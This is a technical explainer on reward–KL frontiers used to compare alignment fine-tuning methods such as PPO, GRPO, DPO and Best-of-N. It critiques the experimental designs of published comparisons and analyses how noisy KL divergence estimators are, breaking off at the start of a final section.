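# Ranking alignment fine-tuning methods on noisy reward–KL frontiers

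## What is a reward–KL frontier?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. Developers usually train one first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally to favour the responses people prefer. This last stage is called alignment fine-tuning. A reward–KL frontier shows the highest average reward that a model can reach in this stage at each level of KL divergence from the starting model. Researchers draw these curves mainly to compare fine-tuning methods, and they usually consider the method with the higher curve better.

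Alignment fine-tuning turns a *reference model*, π_ref, into a *policy*, π, a term from reinforcement learning. A *reward model* r(x, y) assigns a number to a response y to a prompt x. It is usually another neural network, which developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better, so it only approximates those judgements. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calls such a learned score a proxy reward and reserves "gold reward" for a score that would reflect the user's preferences perfectly. The plot's vertical coordinate, R, is the policy's mean reward minus the reference model's.

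The horizontal coordinate, K, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], averaging over responses y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. If the reference model gives a certain response one time in ten, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The differences add up over tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time), so a slight shift at each token can total many nats in a long response. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that K can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one, because the order of the two models matters. The reference model itself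 has K = 0 and R = 0.

### The objective and its solution

Many alignment methods aim, directly or indirectly, at a single objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β, which some papers write as λ or α, sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Divergence is also a rough proxy for how much of the original model's ability survives. Lambert cites a 2026 result by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot. This is decent but imperfect support for using KL as the horizontal axis, since Shenfeld and colleagues measured it in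 the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one.

The objective has an exact solution if the policy may be any probability distribution whatever:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is large, the result stays close to the reference model. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, but any response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

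The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it, along with much else, from one line of algebra and the fact that KL is never negative. Substituting the formula for π_β into the objective shows that, for any policy π and a given prompt, the objective equals

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The policy does not affect the left-hand term. The right-hand term is zero when π is π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the unique best policy.

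Instead of penalizing KL, we can fix a *KL budget*, an upper limit on K, and look for the highest mean reward within it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the two versions are equivalent because the budgeted problem is convex and β is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget. Each budget corresponds to a value of β, up to the point where the model can gain no more reward. Sweeping β from large to small therefore traces the frontier, which is the best mean reward at each budget.

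According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the measured KL was too high and lowered it when the KL was too low, by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL. Most later work fixes β and lets the KL vary.

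### Why the curve bends, and why its slope is β

A toy case shows the shape. Suppose responses are either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the reference model gives a good one 10% of the time. The solution above then raises the share of good responses as β falls:

| β | Share of good responses | R | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.23 | 90% | 0.8 | 1.76 |
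| near 0 | 100% | 0.9 | 2.30 |

The first 0.4 of reward requires 0.5 nats of KL divergence, the next 0.4 requires 1.25 nats, and the last 0.1 requires more than 0.5 nats. The curve keeps rising but becomes steadily less steep.

The same holds in general. Write t for 1/β. A proof in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) contains both of the derivatives one needs: as t increases, mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π_β, and KL rises at t times that variance. Dividing one by the other gives

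dR/dK = 1/t = β.

So the slope of the frontier at each point is the β whose optimum lies there. Because a variance cannot be negative, lowering β moves the optimum up and to the right, where the slope is smaller, so the frontier is concave. The same argument holds when averaging over many prompts, as long as one β applies to all of them.

The same result follows from the envelope theorem in economics. Let F(β) be the best attainable value of R − βK. If β rises slightly, the optimal policy shifts, but a small shift in policy at an optimum has no first-order effect on the objective. Only the direct effect of the increase in β remains, so F falls at the rate K. For a fixed KL budget, β is what economists call a shadow price, so an extra hundredth of a nat adds about β/100 to the best attainable reward. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the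 formula needs no convexity or other structure in the set of choices, only that F be differentiable at the point in question. This is useful here because a neural network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution, and the set of policies it can represent may not be convex or have other convenient structure.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to give the same policy. Comparing β between papers that use different reward models is therefore not very informative.

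### Four methods

The solution π_β has a simple formula but is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Practical methods approximate it in different ways, and four of them appear often in comparisons.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and updates the weights towards the better ones. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its characteristic feature, a clipped objective that removes the incentive to change any probability too much in one update.
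- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) resembles PPO but drops the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one with the group's average, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for π_β so that the policy's own log-probabilities, relative to the reference model's, stand in for the reward. Training then amounts to classifying which response in a pair people preferred.
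- **Best-of-N** changes no weights. It draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. N does the work of β: at N = 1 nothing changes, and a larger N means more reward and more divergence.

### The limit for all policies and the curve of one method

In this literature, "frontier" can mean two things. One is the highest reward any policy can reach at each K, which π_β traces out. This limit depends only on the reference model, the reward model and the prompts. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policy dominates every alignment technique by definition. The other is the highest reward a particular method reaches at each K, given its network, data and training procedure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the two separately, estimating the limit from the reference model's samples. Most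 comparisons show only the methods' curves.

If a policy π has divergence K on some prompt, and β is chosen so that π_β has the same divergence, the algebra above shows that π's reward is exactly β·KL(π‖π_β) below the limit. Yang and colleagues prove the closely related bound that a policy within the KL budget and within ε of the best reward is within ε/β nats of the optimal policy. Two methods that both come very close to the limit at the same K must therefore have produced nearly the same model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a restricted set of policies, such as those a given network can represent, where the best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π_β.

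A perfect optimiser limited to a restricted set of policies would still trace a rising, concave curve as β fell, although it would skip any points where the boundary of the attainable set dips inward. Real training may not trace such a curve, because it may stop short of the optimum or aim at a slightly different one. GRPO aims at a different one because its standard form divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards for that prompt. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, without clipping and with very large groups, GRPO multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of this standardised reward rather than the raw reward. In effect, each prompt gets its own β, which is smallest where responses differ least in reward. Reaching the frontier for all policies requires the same β for every prompt, so even a flawless GRPO run would generally end somewhat below it, using KL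 divergence on prompts with little reward to gain.

### Comparing methods on the plot

Researchers compare methods at equal K, or over a range of K, because reward alone is a poor measure. Suppose one model gains 2 points of reward at 5 nats and another gains the same 2 points at 12 nats. The second has moved much further from the reference model for no extra reward. Lowering β also usually raises the measured reward, whatever the method. Some of that rise may be spurious. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in a proxy reward do more damage to the gold reward as β shrinks.

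A *setting* is one method with one choice of hyperparameters, such as DPO with β = 0.1. A *run* is one training of a setting with one random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at some step of a run. Each checkpoint gives one point on the plot, so a single run can supply many. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, made 22 runs and evaluated the model after every 100 training steps. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run share a seed and most of their training history, so a plot with many points may rest on few independent runs.

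One point *dominates* another if it has at least as much reward and no more divergence, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. A model at K = 5, R = 2 dominates a model at K = 12, R = 2. It does not dominate a model at K = 12, R = 3, and choosing between those two requires deciding how much extra reward justifies each additional nat of divergence. One method dominates another over a stated range of K if its frontier is at or above the other's throughout the range and above it somewhere. The range matters because one method can have higher reward at small K and lower reward at large K, in which case neither dominates overall.

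Such comparisons remain common even though the KL penalty is becoming less so. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including GLM-5's and Kimi K3's, omit it, and that in one of his own group's recipes a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward. A policy trained without the penalty still has a K, so it can be plotted. Researchers still sweep β in work on preference tuning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) does so on three datasets and concludes that its new method consistently dominates the frontier. For that method, however, the horizontal axis shows an interpolated KL instead of the plain divergence from the reference model, so the curves are not strictly comparable.

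So far we have treated K and R as known numbers. On a real plot, both are averages over a finite set of prompts and sampled responses, so a fresh sample would give somewhat different averages for the same model. Training again with the same settings but another seed would give a different model, with its own true K and R. The mathematics of the frontier covers neither source of variation, because it describes exact expectations and, for the limit, perfect optimisation. A higher curve could therefore result from this variation rather than from a better method.

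## How have published comparisons drawn these curves?

A reader needs to know how many trained models each curve is based on before trusting that one lies above another. Four comparisons published between 2023 and 2025 differ considerably in design. Researchers reported several training runs of each competing method with the same settings in only one comparison, and those repeats do not appear on the reward–KL plot.

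### The IMDb experiment of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a deliberately simple task. The model received the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier scored each continuation, and its score served as the true reward. The reference model was GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, which they first fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. For preference data, they sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the better one in every pair, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total.

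Most of the methods have some dial that controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the experiment turned each dial through four values:

- **PPO:** a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12.
- **DPO:** β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5.
- **Unlikelihood training**, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other: a weight of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 on the lowering.
- **Preferred-FT**, ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses: no dial, so only the random seed varied.

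PPO came in three versions. One used a reward model learned from the preference pairs. The other two, labelled PPO-GT for "ground truth", used the classifier's score directly. One of these was an off-the-shelf implementation, and the other had normalized rewards and more tuning. The total of 22 runs is consistent with one run for each setting of DPO, unlikelihood and the three PPO versions (20 runs), plus two seeds of Preferred-FT. If so, Rafailov and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings only for Preferred-FT, a minor baseline.

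Rafailov et al. (2023) evaluated every checkpoint up to convergence on a set of test prompts and measured KL over whole responses. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and they concluded that its tradeoff "strictly dominates" PPO's. DPO also had a better frontier than PPO-GT, which is PPO trained with the ground-truth reward. Neither the text nor the figure caption mentions error bars.

A target KL of 6 steers PPO to a divergence of about 6, while the divergence DPO reaches with β = 0.1 depends on the training. The points for the two methods therefore fall at different values of K, and comparing the methods at, for example, K = 5 requires linear interpolation between neighbouring points.

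Plotting checkpoints also changes what the curve means. Training to convergence at each β would give one point per β. Intermediate checkpoints add points on the way from the reference model to each of those endpoints, and a partly trained policy is generally not the optimum for any β. The upper edge of such a plot shows the best combinations of β and stopping time. Comparing these is reasonable, since developers can stop early too, but the edge isn't quite the frontier that theory describes.

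The claim that DPO "strictly dominates" PPO is more believable than one might expect with only one run per setting, because different settings of a method partly serve as repeats. If every run could be scored by its height above some common curve, and the choice of method made no difference, the four DPO runs would beat all four runs of one PPO version in only 1 of 70 equally likely orderings. So if all four DPO runs did lie above the PPO runs, a lucky seed is a poor explanation.

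PPO is the weaker part of this comparison. In theory DPO and PPO-GT have the same optimum, and PPO-GT had better information because it was trained on the actual scores, while DPO was trained only on which of two responses scored higher. If PPO-GT still did worse, its runs must have stopped well short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO optimises more efficiently, but it is just as much evidence about two particular implementations of PPO on a small model. The plot doesn't show the limit for all policies, so a reader can't see how far each method fell short of it.

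The dominance claim also rests on this one task. Summarization and dialogue had no true reward to plot, so Rafailov and colleagues used win rates judged by GPT-4. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. The paper gives no KL values for these win rates, so we can't tell whether DPO moved further from the reference model than PPO did to gain the extra 4 percentage points.

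### One β against four coefficients

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, kept the IMDb task and GPT-2-large but extended DPO to other measures of divergence. Their reverse KL is the K defined earlier. Forward KL swaps the two models, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats them symmetrically. They ran PPO with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, using the classifier's true reward, and DPO with β = 0.1 only. They concluded that DPO had the better reward–divergence frontier. They don't mention repeated seeds or error bars.

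A single β gives a single endpoint, so the DPO curve presumably consists of checkpoints from one run. PPO had two variants with four coefficients each, or eight runs per divergence if each setting ran once. Extra runs usually help the method that gets them, so DPO's lead with fewer runs is stronger evidence in its favor. But the DPO result then depends on one seed, and there is no second run to check whether the first was unusually good.

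The two PPO variants differed only in where they applied the divergence penalty. One subtracted it from the reward, as is usual, and the other applied it as a separate term in the loss. The second variant had the better frontier for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and a family of divergences between them. Wang and colleagues explain that these penalties fluctuate more than reverse KL does, which makes it harder for PPO's value network to learn to predict rewards. Few readers would think of the penalty's placement as part of what "PPO" means, yet it moved the curve. Comparing methods always involves comparing implementations too, and repeating the runs with new seeds would not remove this problem.

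### Two kinds of seed

When a caption mentions several seeds, they may be seeds for training or for sampling responses from a finished model. If a researcher trains one model per β and averages its reward and KL over ten rounds of generation, each with a different seed, the averages give a more precise position for that model. They don't show what reward and KL a second training run would have produced.

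The error bars from such a procedure can mislead because they shrink as the number of generations grows, while the variation between training runs stays the same. Suppose one training run ends with a true reward of 2.0 and another with the same settings would have ended at 2.3. With enough generations from the first model, the estimate will approach 2.0, and a rival method at 2.2 will look clearly better. Only additional training runs can show that the rival may not be better.

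### Counting points on a joint front

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, did repeat their training, and they also applied a statistical test to the frontier. They trained a GPT-2 model, again to write positive IMDb reviews, using two versions of a refined form of the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE. The versions differed only in how they estimated the KL penalty's gradient during training, so this is a cleaner comparison than DPO against PPO. The standard Monte Carlo version uses only the tokens the model sampled, while the "Rao–Blackwellized" version averages exactly over all possible next tokens.

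First they trained five models with each estimator and plotted the mean and standard deviation of reward and of KL at every training step. The Monte Carlo runs varied widely, while the Rao–Blackwellized runs all reached high reward at moderate KL. They measured KL with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and saw the same overall trend with the Monte Carlo estimator.

These plots show reward and KL separately against training time, so they don't show how the two varied together across runs, which matters for a frontier. If the runs with the highest reward also had the highest KL, all the runs may have been at different points on the same curve. If some runs had higher reward at the same KL, they were really better. Separate bands for reward and KL look the same in both cases.

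To draw the frontier, Amini and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained 18 models with each estimator, varying β between 0.01 and 0.1. They pooled the results and kept the points that no other point dominated, known as the Pareto front. Models trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator made up 76% of the points on this front and 95% of those with KL below 5. Both shares were statistically significant under a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the estimator labels among the results and checks how often chance alone gives a share at least as large as the real one.

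A method's share of a joint front is the fraction of undominated points it supplies. This share doesn't measure how much better those points are, and it depends on where the β values put the points. Suppose method A is better by 0.01 of reward at low KL, method B is better by 1.0 at high KL, and equal β gives both methods equal KL. If 14 of the 18 β values land in the low region, A supplies 14 of the 18 points on the front, or 78%. If a different choice of β puts only 4 there, A's share falls to 22%, even though the two curves haven't changed. In both cases, the share doesn't show that B's advantage is a hundred times larger than A's.

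The share also depends on how closely the points are spaced. Suppose A's curve lies 0.01 above B's everywhere, both rise by 0.3 per nat, and B has a point at K = 2.0. If A's nearest point to the left is at K = 1.9, its reward is 0.03 lower than A would reach at 2.0, and so 0.02 below B's point. B's point therefore stays on the front, although A is better at every KL. When points are sparse, a small but consistent advantage may leave the share near 50%, and adding more β values could push it towards 100%.

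The reported percentages must also count some unit other than one point per model, perhaps checkpoints. With at most 18 Rao–Blackwellized models, the only count that rounds to 95% is 18 out of 19, so all 18 would have to lie on the front with KL below 5. They would also lie on the full front, because only points with equal or lower KL can dominate a point. But 18 is 78% of 23 and 75% of 24, so no front size gives the reported 76%.

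A permutation test that shuffled checkpoints individually would treat 36 runs as if there were far more, and so overstate significance. Shuffling the labels of whole runs avoids this problem. The cut-off at 5 also deserves some caution, because a range chosen after seeing the plot tends to favour whatever the plot already shows.

Still, the direction of the result is believable. Eighteen runs on each side is a lot for this literature, and the five repeated runs agree with it. A front also keeps only the extreme points, which should favour the more erratic method, yet the Monte Carlo version was more erratic and contributed fewer points.

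### Thousands of runs and no KL axis

The largest of the four comparisons, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), has no reward–KL plot. It reports more than 3,500 training runs of about seventeen algorithms (the introduction lists sixteen and the table of win rates has eighteen). Spangher and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open model, in three settings: summarizing Reddit posts with a learned reward model, the same task with a rule-based reward, and a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a grid of three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of one parameter specific to that algorithm.

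That grid has 27 settings, so testing seventeen algorithms in three situations would take 1,377 runs. The reported total is about two and a half times as large. Repeated seeds could explain some of the difference, but Spangher and colleagues don't describe any. Extra settings explain at least part of it, since several of the winning runs used a learning rate outside the stated grid, 5 × 10⁻⁷.

To choose the best run of each algorithm, they filtered the sweep by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference text. They then compared each winner with the model before alignment on 200 prompts, using a larger Gemma model as the judge. They name IPO (a relative of DPO), DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N as consistently the top performers. Here are some of the win rates from the larger judge:

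| Algorithm | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

"Consistently" is too strong for two of these. IPO barely beat the unaligned model on dialogue, and Best-of-N scored a point below PPO there. The order within the leading group is also uncertain. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and that number is enough to distinguish a win rate of about 60% from 50%. Comparing two algorithms is harder because both win rates are uncertain. If we treat the two results as independent, the same 80% chance requires a gap of about 13 points. GRPO's lead over PPO on summarization exceeds that, but its lead over DPO is less than half as large. The judge adds more uncertainty, since its accuracy was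 only 70%. If its mistakes were random, they would shrink a true gap between two algorithms to 40% of its size.

All of this concerns how well 200 prompts measure one selected model per algorithm. Another seed might have produced a different winner, and picking the best of many runs tends to overstate every algorithm's performance. The equal grids at least give each algorithm a similar number of chances.

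The main gap for a frontier comparison is that the KL of each finished model wasn't measured. In the summarization runs with a learned reward model, GRPO's best run used a KL coefficient of 0.3 and Best-of-N's used 0.05. The two winners may sit at quite different distances from the reference model, so we can't tell from the win rates whether GRPO would still lead at equal KL. The runs already included the sweep over KL coefficients that a frontier plot needs, so measuring each finished model's KL would have produced curves for all the algorithms with little extra work.

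Studies also use the same label for different methods, so pooling their results by label would mix those methods. Spangher and colleagues' DPO collects new preferences during training, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' DPO learns from a fixed set. Spangher and colleagues' Best-of-N trains a model to imitate the best of several samples, instead of choosing among samples when a user sends a prompt.

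### The designs side by side

| Study | Training | Repeats with the same settings | Horizontal axis | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 22 runs, with four settings for each main method | Preferred-FT only | KL over whole responses | None mentioned |
| Wang and colleagues | Four coefficients for each of two PPO variants, one β for DPO | None mentioned | KL or another divergence | None mentioned |
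| Amini and colleagues, β sweep | 18 models per estimator | None mentioned | KL | Permutation test on shares of the front |
| Amini and colleagues, repeated runs | Five models per estimator | Five | Training step | Standard deviation across runs |
| Spangher and colleagues | Over 3,500 runs, with 27 stated settings for most algorithms | None mentioned | No KL axis | Power calculation for 200 prompts |

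## How precisely can one trained model be placed on the plot?

Researchers can only estimate a finished model's K and R from sampled responses, and their choice of KL estimator alone can change the noise in K more than twentyfold. The errors in K and R are related, so for a model close to the frontier they can largely cancel when researchers estimate how far below the frontier it lies.

### Three estimators of KL

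For a single prompt, call ℓ(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) the log-ratio of a response y. K is its mean under the policy. (Best-of-N has no log-probabilities of its own, so its KL needs separate treatment.)

The *plain Monte Carlo* estimator draws M responses and averages their log-ratios:

K̂ = (1/M)·Σ ℓ(y_m).

The KL estimate is unbiased, and its variance is Var(ℓ)/M, where ℓ is the log-ratio of a single response and M is the number of sampled responses. Some responses are less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so their log-ratios are negative. With few samples, the estimate can also be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

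Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed an alternative called *k3*, which many training libraries now include. It adds a term to each log-ratio before averaging:

k3(y) = ℓ(y) + ρ(y) − 1, where ρ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y).

The mean of ρ under the policy is exactly 1, provided the policy can still produce every response that the reference model can. The extra term therefore changes nothing on average. Statisticians call such a term a control variate: its mean is known, and its noise offsets some of the noise in the estimate. Here ρ is small when ℓ is large. Amini and colleagues give the variance of k3 as

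[Var(ℓ) + Var(ρ) − 2J]/M,

where J is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. So k3 is less noisy than the plain estimator only if Var(ρ) is below 2J.

Schulman tested the plain estimator and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the KL for the plain estimator and 1.42 times for k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for the plain estimator and 1.7 times for k3, so most of k3's advantage had gone. For two normal distributions of equal width, we can calculate the variance per sample exactly. If the true KL is K, the variance is 2K for the plain estimator and e^(2K) − 1 − 2K for k3. These are equal at about 0.63 nats, and above that k3 is noisier. At 5 nats, which plots of alignment methods often reach or exceed, the standard deviation is 3.2 for the plain estimator and 148 for k3.

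A third formula from the same post, k2 = ½ℓ², had a bias of 0.2% in the first test and 25% in the second. For these normal distributions, the bias is K/2 times the true value, so at 6 nats k2 would give four times the true value.

The *Rao–Blackwellized* estimator, familiar from Amini and colleagues' training runs, averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one:

K̂ = (1/M)·Σ over responses Σ over positions KL(π(next token) ‖ π_ref(next token)).

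Each inner KL is conditioned on the text so far. The estimator is unbiased and never negative. According to Amini and colleagues, calculating it takes the same order of compute as sampling the responses.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than the plain estimator, although Amini and colleagues also stated a theorem that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, gives a counterexample. The reference model produces three responses, ax, bx and bz, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The policy produces ax and bx half the time each. Both have a log-ratio of ln 2, so the plain estimator returns 0.69 every time, which is correct. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator returns 0.14 if the first token is a and 1.24 if it is b. Its average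 is also correct, but it varies between samples and the plain estimator does not.

### What the estimators did on a real model

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They took the openings of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. Splitting these into small batches showed how much each estimate would vary:

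| Estimator | Mean estimate of K | Standard deviation, one response per prompt | Standard deviation, ten per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Even with ten responses per prompt, k3 was noisier than the plain estimator with one, because of the ratio ρ. This ratio is enormous for a response that the reference model gives readily and the tuned model almost never gives, usually a negative review on this task. Such a response rarely appears in the sample, but it dominates the average when it does. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts.

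Amini and colleagues attribute the k3 estimate's low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability, but a failure to sample rare responses could explain it equally well. The k3 estimate differs from the plain one only by the average of ρ − 1, so a shortfall of 0.48 means that the sampled values of ρ averaged 0.52 instead of 1. If the log-ratios were roughly normal, half of ρ's true mean would come from responses that occur about once in 8,500 draws, and the experiment drew only 4,000 per prompt. This kind of error usually makes the KL estimate too small, so the model appears to have reached its reward with less divergence than it really did.

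The standard deviations in the table apply to an average over all 512 prompts. Multiplying 0.16 by √512 gives about 3.6 nats for a single response, close to the √(2K) = 3.7 expected from a normal distribution. When Re and colleagues repeated the test with their own DPO model, they found a KL of 6.69 and standard deviations of 3.32 for the plain estimator, 35.67 for k3 and 2.05 for the Rao–Blackwellized one. These appear to be for single responses, and they follow the same pattern.

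The benefit of Rao–Blackwellization depends heavily on the pair of models. In the original test it cut the variance by about half. For responses of up to 256 tokens, Re and colleagues found the following variances relative to the plain estimator:

| Policy and reference model | Relative variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, before and after DPO on film reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 (8 billion parameters), before and after DPO | 0.77 |
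| Gemma-2 (9 billion), before and after preference training | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2, successive rounds of that training | 0.06–0.11 |

The gains were largest where the two models were close. A relative variance of 0.86 reduces variance only as much as sampling about 16% more responses would, which may not justify writing new code. As in the counterexample, the plain estimator had the lower variance on 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts.

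### KL per response and KL per token

The horizontal axis of a reward–KL plot normally shows the KL of whole responses. Training code often reports a per-token figure instead. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, has a typical formula: it adds up k3 over every token in a group of responses and divides by the total number of tokens. (The divergence there is from the teacher.)

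Dividing KL by response length can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose one method produces 100-token responses at 0.10 nats per token and another produces 200-token responses at 0.08. The second has a lower KL per token but a higher KL per response, 16 nats against 10. Alignment training often changes response length, so a per-token axis can't replace K unless the plot also gives the mean length.

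Computing k3 for each token and summing the results gives an unbiased estimate of K, because each term has the right mean given the text before it. Single-token ratios are also much less extreme than their product over a whole response. Amini and colleagues tested the product, so the figure of 2.54 is not a reason to avoid the summed version.

All of this holds only if the responses were sampled from the policy whose probabilities enter the formula. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 computed on tokens from any other source still gives a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates either KL. Evaluations can easily introduce this mismatch. If a researcher samples at temperature 0.7 (which favours likely tokens) but scores the responses with the probabilities at temperature 1, the result is not the KL of either policy. Re and colleagues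 avoided the problem by sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

The estimator used in the training loss may not be the right one for the plot. *KDRL* describes k3 as unbiased in value but biased in its gradient, and k2 as the reverse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports a simulation with short binary sequences in which every estimator tested had the right mean, but only the plain one, when subtracted from the reward, gave unbiased gradients. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) lists Kimi k1.5 as a model trained with k2 and DeepSeekMath as one trained with k3. A developer may have good reasons for choosing a particular estimator, but a KL copied from the training log depends on that choice, so it is safer to measure K again on the finished model.

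### More responses or more prompts?

The standard deviations in Amini and colleagues' table describe repeated sampling of responses to the same 512 prompts. They don't include the effect of choosing other prompts. If a researcher draws P prompts at random and samples M responses to each, the variance of the estimated KL is

B/P + W/(P·M).

Here W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt, and B is the variance of the true KL across prompts. Extra responses reduce only the second term. The same formula holds for reward, with its own B and W.

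If the spread within prompts is 3.6 nats, as in the film-review test, and the true KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error with 512 prompts is 0.21 nats for one response per prompt and 0.14 for ten. Sampling more responses per prompt can never bring it below 0.13. Sampling the same 5,120 responses from 5,120 different prompts would bring it down to 0.07.

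The error bar should include B if the claim is about film reviews in general, but not if it is only about these 512 prompts. Two methods evaluated on the same prompts share much of this prompt-to-prompt variation, so a comparison should start from the difference between them on each prompt.

### Why the two errors can cancel

Multiplying an error in K by β, the frontier's slope at the model's K, converts it to an equivalent error in R. Overstating K by 0.16 nats has the same effect on the model's height relative to the frontier as understating R by 0.16β, which is 0.016 at β = 0.1 and 0.16 at β = 1. This slope may differ from the coefficient used in the model's training.

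It would be natural to combine this converted error with the error in reward as if the two were independent. For a model near the frontier that is badly wrong. The argument is a derivation made here, not a published result about alignment methods, but it needs only the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of that formula gives, for a single prompt,

ℓ(y) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this line in proving their limit on reward. It also has a consequence for noise. Average it over M sampled responses, subtract the true means, and log Z disappears:

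(error in mean reward) = β × (error in plain Monte Carlo KL).

The estimated point therefore lies on the frontier's tangent at the true point, a line of slope β, so sampling noise moves it along the frontier rather than off it. If the sample contains too many high-reward responses, the estimated reward is too high. The policy has raised the probability of those responses most, so the estimated KL is also too high, by an exactly proportional amount.

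This is exact for the tangent to the frontier and approximate for the frontier itself. Because the frontier bends downwards, points on the tangent lie above it by about β/(2M) on average, where M is the number of responses. With β = 0.1 and M = 100, the average gap is about 0.0005.

For any model and any estimator, the variance of the vertical position relative to a line of slope β is

Var(R̂ − βK̂) = Var(R̂) + β²·Var(K̂) − 2β·Cov(R̂, K̂).

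At the optimum, if a researcher estimates reward and KL by plain Monte Carlo on the same responses, the first two terms are equal and the covariance term cancels both. If the researcher uses separate batches of responses for the two, the covariance is zero and both terms remain.

Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, published the counterpart of this result for variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions that are hard to compute. Their objective can also be written as an expected score minus a KL divergence. They pointed out that when the approximation is exact, sampling every part of the objective gives the same value each time, while computing the KL exactly and sampling only the rest leaves noise. Replacing their prior with π_ref and their likelihood with exp(r/β) turns their objective into (R̂ − βK̂)/β, apart from a constant.

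### A better KL estimate can give a worse gap

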